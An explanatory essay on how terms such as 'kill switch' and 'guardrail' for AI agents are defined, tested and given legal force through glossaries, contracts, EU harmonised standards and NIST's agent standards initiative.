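Organisations often build new glossaries from older ones, which spreads some definitions without necessarily making them uniform. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from NIST's list unless otherwise noted. Since NIST may offer up to five definitions of a term, another state could copy from the same list and choose a different definition.

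The certification body HITRUST quotes most definitions word for word. It marks those it has changed to suit its own framework as "adapted" or "derived", so readers at least know to check the original. *AI Technology Concepts*, a vocabulary hosted by the web standards organisation W3C, draws on both ISO/IEC 22989 and the EU AI Act. Its editors keep concepts from the Act in a separate extension, which should make it easier to tell legal definitions from general ones.

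The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) is meant to give clinicians, compliance staff and engineers the shared language its publishers found they lacked. It may well help hospital staff understand each other better, but a supplier that sells the same agent to hospitals and banks now has another set of definitions to compare.

Commercial glossaries define the terms that the official lists leave out, but their definitions contradict one another, as PointGuard AI's and Roval AI's do for "circuit breaker". A vendor can write a definition that its product already meets, and competitors don't have to accept it.

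Official glossaries have more authority, but they don't require anyone to build a mechanism, test it or pay for its failure. If ISO/IEC defined "kill switch", the companies covered by H.R. 9917 would have the same duties as before, unless lawmakers or the Secretary of Homeland Security adopted the definition or a court used it to interpret the bill. A contract can make even a vendor's glossary binding by referring to it. The buyer should then attach a dated copy, because the vendor can change its web page after both parties sign.

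## Writing a definition that can be tested, and getting it adopted

A buyer who keeps a dated copy of a vendor's definition is safe from later changes, but the vendor has still chosen the wording. Anyone who wants a more neutral definition has to write one or persuade a committee to write it. The method for writing definitions is older than AI. ISO 704 sets out the general principles, and ISO 10241-1, which iTeh Standards' *Terminological entries in standards* summarises, applies them to entries in technical standards.

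### How terminologists build an entry

Terminologists start with the concept and then name it. The *Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary*, written for ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology, describes the work as "less about terms, and more about concepts". If people use one word for three mechanisms, the vocabulary needs a separate entry for each.

A definition names a broader concept and adds the features that set the defined term apart. A reasonable definition of *pause* is "stop after which the agent can continue the same task from its saved state", where *stop* is the broader concept and the rest distinguishes a pause from other stops. This covers both a pause that ends on a timer and one that lasts until somebody has finished an investigation. A drafter who needs to tell those apart can add a feature and write a separate entry for *timed pause*.

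To check a definition, the drafter puts it in place of the term in a real sentence. "The operator ordered a pause" becomes "The operator ordered a stop after which the agent can continue the same task from its saved state", which is clumsy but means the same. "It must work within one minute" is a requirement, and it fails as a definition of *kill switch* because it cannot replace the term in "the supplier shall provide a kill switch". Under the drafting rules of oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, a definition must be able to replace its term and must not contain a requirement. ISO and IEC have the same rules.

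The drafter also has to avoid circular definitions. Defining a kill switch as a "switch that kills an AI system" is obviously circular, but the problem can also arise across several entries. Roval AI's glossary calls a circuit breaker a runtime kill switch, while PointGuard AI counts circuit breakers among kill switches. A company that took one definition from each would be using each term to define the other.

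Finally, the entry marks which name to use. ISO's system distinguishes preferred terms, admitted terms (acceptable alternatives) and deprecated terms (to be avoided). The driving standard J3016 similarly advises against "self-driving". The name should also translate well, since JTC 1 writes its standards only in English and national bodies translate them. One of its committees had to replace the term "moniker" because some translations were unacceptable. "Kill switch" and "guardrail" are metaphors, so they could easily cause the same trouble.

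### An entry for "kill switch"

The following entry is an illustration, and no standards body has adopted it. It starts from a loose definition that many people would accept: "means of shutting down an AI system in an emergency". The online shop's stop button fits this definition, although six refunds went out after the supervisor pressed it.

The first weakness is the term "AI system", which leaves room to argue that the script that pays the refunds is ordinary software. The entry should instead refer to "a specified AI agent and the actions it has started". It should also say that the switch is "for an authorised person", which excludes a stranger who copies somebody's display name and distinguishes a kill switch from a circuit breaker, which works without an operator. "Within a specified time" can replace "emergency", which implies speed only vaguely. The mechanism is the same in a drill,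 and nobody should have to prove that an emergency exists before testing it.

"Shutting down" is the hardest part to replace, because the shop's auditors could read "halt" in four ways. The entry can instead refer to the result, a specified safe state.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | agent kill switch |
| Admitted term | emergency stop |
| Discouraged terms | off switch; stop button, because a button is only one way to give the command; circuit breaker, for a stop that a person starts |
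| Definition | means for an authorised person to bring a specified AI agent, and the actions it has started, to a specified safe state within a specified time |
| Note | The agent program may keep running if the specified safe state allows it. |

The definition uses "means for" so that a switch that works too slowly still counts as a kill switch. An auditor can then report that the kill switch failed its time limit. KILLBENCH defines a switch as a kill switch only if it acts before any harm is complete, so an auditor using that definition would have to report that the shop had no kill switch.

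The definition contains no number or test because those belong in the requirements. A drafter who substitutes it into "the supplier shall provide an agent kill switch" will see that the contract still has to specify the agent, the authorised people, the safe state and the time. For the refund agent, the requirement might look like this:

| What the contract specifies | Illustrative requirement for the refund agent |
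|---|---|
| Object | The three workers, the refund queue and the script that pays refunds |
| Authority | Any shift supervisor, after logging in |
| Time limit | 60 seconds from the command to the safe state |
| Resulting state | No refund is waiting for automatic payment, the payment log is complete, and staff can still issue refunds by hand |
| Restart | Only with the finance manager's approval |
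| Test | A tester puts twelve refunds in the queue, issues a new credential and has a supervisor give the command. The queue must be clear after 60 seconds, and the payment service's own log must show no further refund from the agent during the next 15 minutes. |

The new credential makes this a test of the worst case. The shop's original button would fail, because it left existing credentials valid.

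A 60-second limit still gives the script time to send one refund. If the shop can't accept that, it can shorten the limit without changing the definition.

### Suppliers who build to the letter

A supplier can also meet a precise definition without doing what the buyer wanted. If the contract had required only that all workers end within 60 seconds, the original button would have passed while the script kept paying refunds.

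The usual remedy is functional wording, which describes the result instead of the device. "No refund is waiting for automatic payment" applies whether the supplier uses a queue, a script or a method not yet invented. But a determined supplier could still schedule the refunds for the next day in another system and argue that they were no longer waiting. The buyer can reword the definition to rule this out, but only once someone has thought of it. Results also take more work to test than devices, because the tester has to watch another company's payment log for fifteen minutes.

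Legislators have the same difficulty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains that the Act's definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. Safety components can count as high-risk. Under the amendment, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only improve performance or convenience do not count.

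That is clearer, but it gives a provider a reason to choose its description carefully. A company selling software that slows warehouse robots when people come near might prefer to call it traffic optimisation. The Act limits this because a system's intended purpose also includes what the provider writes in its instructions and advertising, so a regulator could compare the official description with those materials.

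Functional wording and good tests reduce the risk that a supplier will build a product that satisfies a definition without serving its purpose, but they don't remove it. A buyer will still need someone who can recognise when a product that passed every test is no good.

### An entry for "guardrail"

The entry for *guardrail* needs a different approach because people use the word for limits as different as a filter and an agreement between presidents. A committee would have little chance of getting them all to adopt one meaning. The committee could keep the broad word for general discussion and require a qualifier wherever a document uses it to impose a duty. These entries are also illustrations.

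| Term | Illustrative definition |
|---|---|
| guardrail | limit on what an AI system does or on what people may do with it |
| runtime guardrail | guardrail that a program separate from the model enforces on inputs, outputs or tool calls while the system is running |
| instructed guardrail | guardrail that depends on the model following its standing instructions |
| trained guardrail | guardrail that a developer has built into the model's weights |
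| contractual guardrail | guardrail that a supplier's terms or a contract imposes |
| statutory guardrail | guardrail that a law imposes |
| interstate guardrail | guardrail that governments have agreed |

Each qualifier has to identify where the limit comes from. "Robust guardrail" would not help, because the buyer would still not know what to test. The broad definition excludes a few things, such as the explanations of a model's decisions that Kandikatla and Radeljić count as guardrails.

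The phrase "separate from the model" means that a system prompt doesn't count as a runtime guardrail, since a model may not follow its instructions. This is debatable, because OpenAI and others also call system prompts guardrails. They can still do so under this scheme, but a supplier that has promised a runtime guardrail can't meet that promise with a system prompt.

The amended AI Act shows that a qualifier does not make a term clear without a definition. The preamble to the European Union regulation suggests measures that providers could take to stop systems from generating sexual images of people without their consent. These include "runtime prompt guardrails", which the preamble does not define. The phrase could mean checks on the prompts that users type, or standing instructions in the system prompt. The first reading is more likely because the preamble lists "safe prompt design" separately.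 But it also lists filtering separately, so it is unclear what kind of check a prompt guardrail would be.

As with the kill switch, the tests belong in a requirement. For example, the company with the invoice-paying agent might buy a runtime guardrail under a contract that allows the guardrail to miss at most 5% of fraudulent invoices.

The number of test invoices is easy to overlook. If the filter catches all ten fraudulent invoices in a test, the buyer has learnt little, because a filter that misses 10% of frauds would do that about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Catching all 60 in a larger test is much stronger evidence, because a filter that misses 5% of frauds would do that less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

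This calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones fraudsters will send. Fraudsters change their methods, so the contract should require new test invoices every so often, and the supplier shouldn't see them in advance.

### What a vague word is good for

One argument against shared definitions is that people sometimes cooperate better without them. In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. The people who built the museum's collection never agreed on what it was for. The director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment, the patron wanted to preserve a record of Californian nature, and many of the trappers who supplied animals wanted to be paid.

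Star and Griesemer argued that the groups could work together because of what they called boundary objects, such as specimens and maps of California. Each group could use these objects for its own purposes, but everyone could still recognise them. Insisting on one purpose might have driven some of the groups away.

The vagueness of "guardrail" may also help governments agree. When Trump reported that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", neither government had to decide whether the term meant filters, laws or limits on weapons. They might not have agreed if their negotiators had needed to define it first.

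A trapper could be vague about the theory of evolution, but the museum's director gave collectors detailed instructions for recording where and when they had caught an animal, because a specimen without that information was scientifically almost worthless. Star and Griesemer treat standardised methods as half of the explanation for the museum's success, and they count standardised forms as one kind of boundary object.

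The guardrail entries let politicians keep the broad word while they negotiate, and let drafters add the qualifier when somebody has to build or test something. Two organisations that can't give up their own terms can keep them and use a crosswalk like the OECD's to show where the meanings differ.

The objection still holds when the parties agree only because the terms are vague. Defining the terms would then expose their disagreement, and they might abandon the agreement. That risk may justify vagueness in a diplomatic statement, but it is a much weaker reason for vagueness in a contract about refunds, because the disagreement will emerge anyway the first time a refund goes wrong.

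### How an entry gains force

A committee's vocabulary has little force by itself but gains some when another standard refers to it. Standards normally include a sentence stating that the terms and definitions in certain other documents apply, and the oneM2M template has a blank for this. Anyone who audits a company against the referring standard must then use the committee's definitions. The reference should include a date, because an undated one brings in later editions, which may differ from the one the drafters read.

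Inherited definitions can also cause trouble. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, uses ISO's general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The European Commission decided that companies could not use ISO/IEC 42001 to show that they meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and partly because the two management systems had different overall objectives.

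A legislature can copy a definition into a statute, which makes it binding on everyone the statute covers. The European Union also has a middle option, in which a company that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to comply with the law. This presumption already applies to machine builders.

The quickest way to get a definition adopted is to put it in a contract. The payment company could attach both tables to its agreement with the online shop tomorrow. If it did the same with every shop it serves, hundreds of firms would soon be using the definition. Governments could do this on a larger scale through their purchasing contracts.

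But a contract binds only the firms that sign it. The shop can't promise that its agent will stop within 60 seconds if the company that hosts the agent hasn't promised the same. The shop would have to put the same definition into its contracts with suppliers, but a small shop may not have the bargaining power to change a large cloud company's terms.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The European route is the most advanced, but it has been slow. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025. The amended request covers the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, which contains the stop button provision.

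The first result is EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect on 14 October 2026 as a harmonised standard, the kind that creates the presumption.

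EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard would have good procedures and documents but would still have to show separately that its stop button satisfies Article 14.

The committee is also preparing a technical report that explains how the standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as including an overview of key terms and definitions. A definition of "safe state" would fit naturally there and would help readers. However, the report will contain no requirements and create no presumption of conformity, so the definition would not protect a company that relied on it.

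If the committee wants to define "safe state" in a harmonised standard, the standard will have to satisfy the European Commission's review checklist. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The illustrative test for the refund agent would probably do quite well on those points.

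A more awkward item on the checklist is that a standard should avoid interpreting the law. A committee that wrote "in Article 14, safe state means..." might therefore have its work rejected. It would be safer to specify what a product must do after the stop command and let the Commission decide whether that is enough for Article 14.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements and how the standards related to one another. By October the work was so late that the two bodies took exceptional measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

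The delay affected the law itself. The July regulation gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

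The American route is newer and carries no legal presumption. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched the programme in February 2026 under the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme aims for companies to adopt agents with confidence, for agents to act securely for their users, and for agents from different makers to work together.

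ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three kinds of work. NIST will support industry-developed standards and American leadership in international standards bodies. It will encourage open-source protocols, which are shared technical rules for how programs communicate. It will fund or conduct research on the security and identity of agents. At the launch, NIST promised research, guidelines and other results within months, after public comment.

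A definition of *kill switch* could come out of any of the three, though none is a vocabulary. A protocol for agents, for example, could include a standard stop message, and engineers might settle the term's meaning that way before any committee finished its glossary. Every company that used the protocol would have to agree on what an agent does when it receives the message, much as exchanges agree on what it means to cancel an order.

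An agent has to recognise who is entitled to stop it, and the research on identity could help with that. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* also describes gap analyses, in which NIST looks for missing standards. Definitions of the terms for stopping an agent would be an obvious candidate.

The resulting guidelines would be voluntary, but the initiative could still have considerable influence because the largest AI developers are American and would probably take part.

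### Definitions that go out of date

A committee can take several years to agree on a definition, and AI changes a lot in that time. A definition of *agent* written in 2021 would soon have needed revision, as the computing threshold in American export controls did in the 1990s.

Drafters can limit the damage by putting the parts that change fastest where they are easiest to revise. In the kill-switch entry, the definition mentions no technology or numbers. The 60-second limit is in the contract, and the parties can change it whenever both agree. A law could define a shutdown by its result and leave time limits and tests to a standard or a regulator's rule.

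A definition is much slower to revise in a statute than in a contract. Fixing a bad one in the shop's contract would take an afternoon. The amendment to the definition of "safety component" needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and it took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption, even as part of an urgent package.

Version numbers help too, as long as everyone knows which version applies. A harmonised standard has legal effect only after the Commission cites it, so a company can't assume that a new edition gives it the same protection as the old one. The citation requirement prevents a private committee from changing legal duties by itself, but it adds a further delay to every correction.

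Neither remedy helps if the concept itself changes. The kill-switch entry works only if somebody can specify the agent. If a task moves between hundreds of short-lived agents belonging to different companies, as may soon be common, "a specified AI agent" could be the wrong unit, and changing the time limit would not fix the entry.

### Who writes the definition

A committee that defines *kill switch* decides what thousands of companies have to build. A cloud company would prefer a definition that its existing product meets, and a government might prefer one that suits its own industry. NIST's page on its initiative lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the aims.

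In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argued that a few large companies dominated European AI standard-setting. It said the public should know whom the experts worked for and be able to read the committee's minutes.

The European Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. It also argued that industry had to play a central part, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. But the Commission has no official statistics on membership. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check either side's claim.

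A count of experts would not show how much each one takes part. A large company can pay several people to attend every meeting for years, while a charity may send one person to a few. The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. The consumer body, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for these groups to contribute to international standards.

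Their participation seems to have had some effect. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental organisation, though, appears mostly to follow the AI work from a distance.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public must be able to see finished harmonised standards. The Ombudsman had noted earlier in the inquiry that the court did not decide whether this extends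 to minutes or lists of participants.

Open committees are the main remedy for this concentration of power, but they are slow. The October 2025 measures gave the most delayed drafts to a small group and, as CMS reported, cut the number of stages before publication. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. A faster process produces definitions that are less out of date, but fewer people have a say in them.

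The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" if the committee's standards prove inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to. Doing so would give the power to officials instead of companies. Officials are more accountable to the public, but they may know less about how agents work.

This objection is the hardest to answer fully. Anyone may comment on a draft European standard during its public enquiry, and member states or the European Parliament can formally object after the Commission has cited it. An online shop that can't spare an employee for committee meetings could use the enquiry to point out that a definition ignores queued refunds. By then, though, the committee will probably have settled what the definition covers, so the shop would be asking it to start again.
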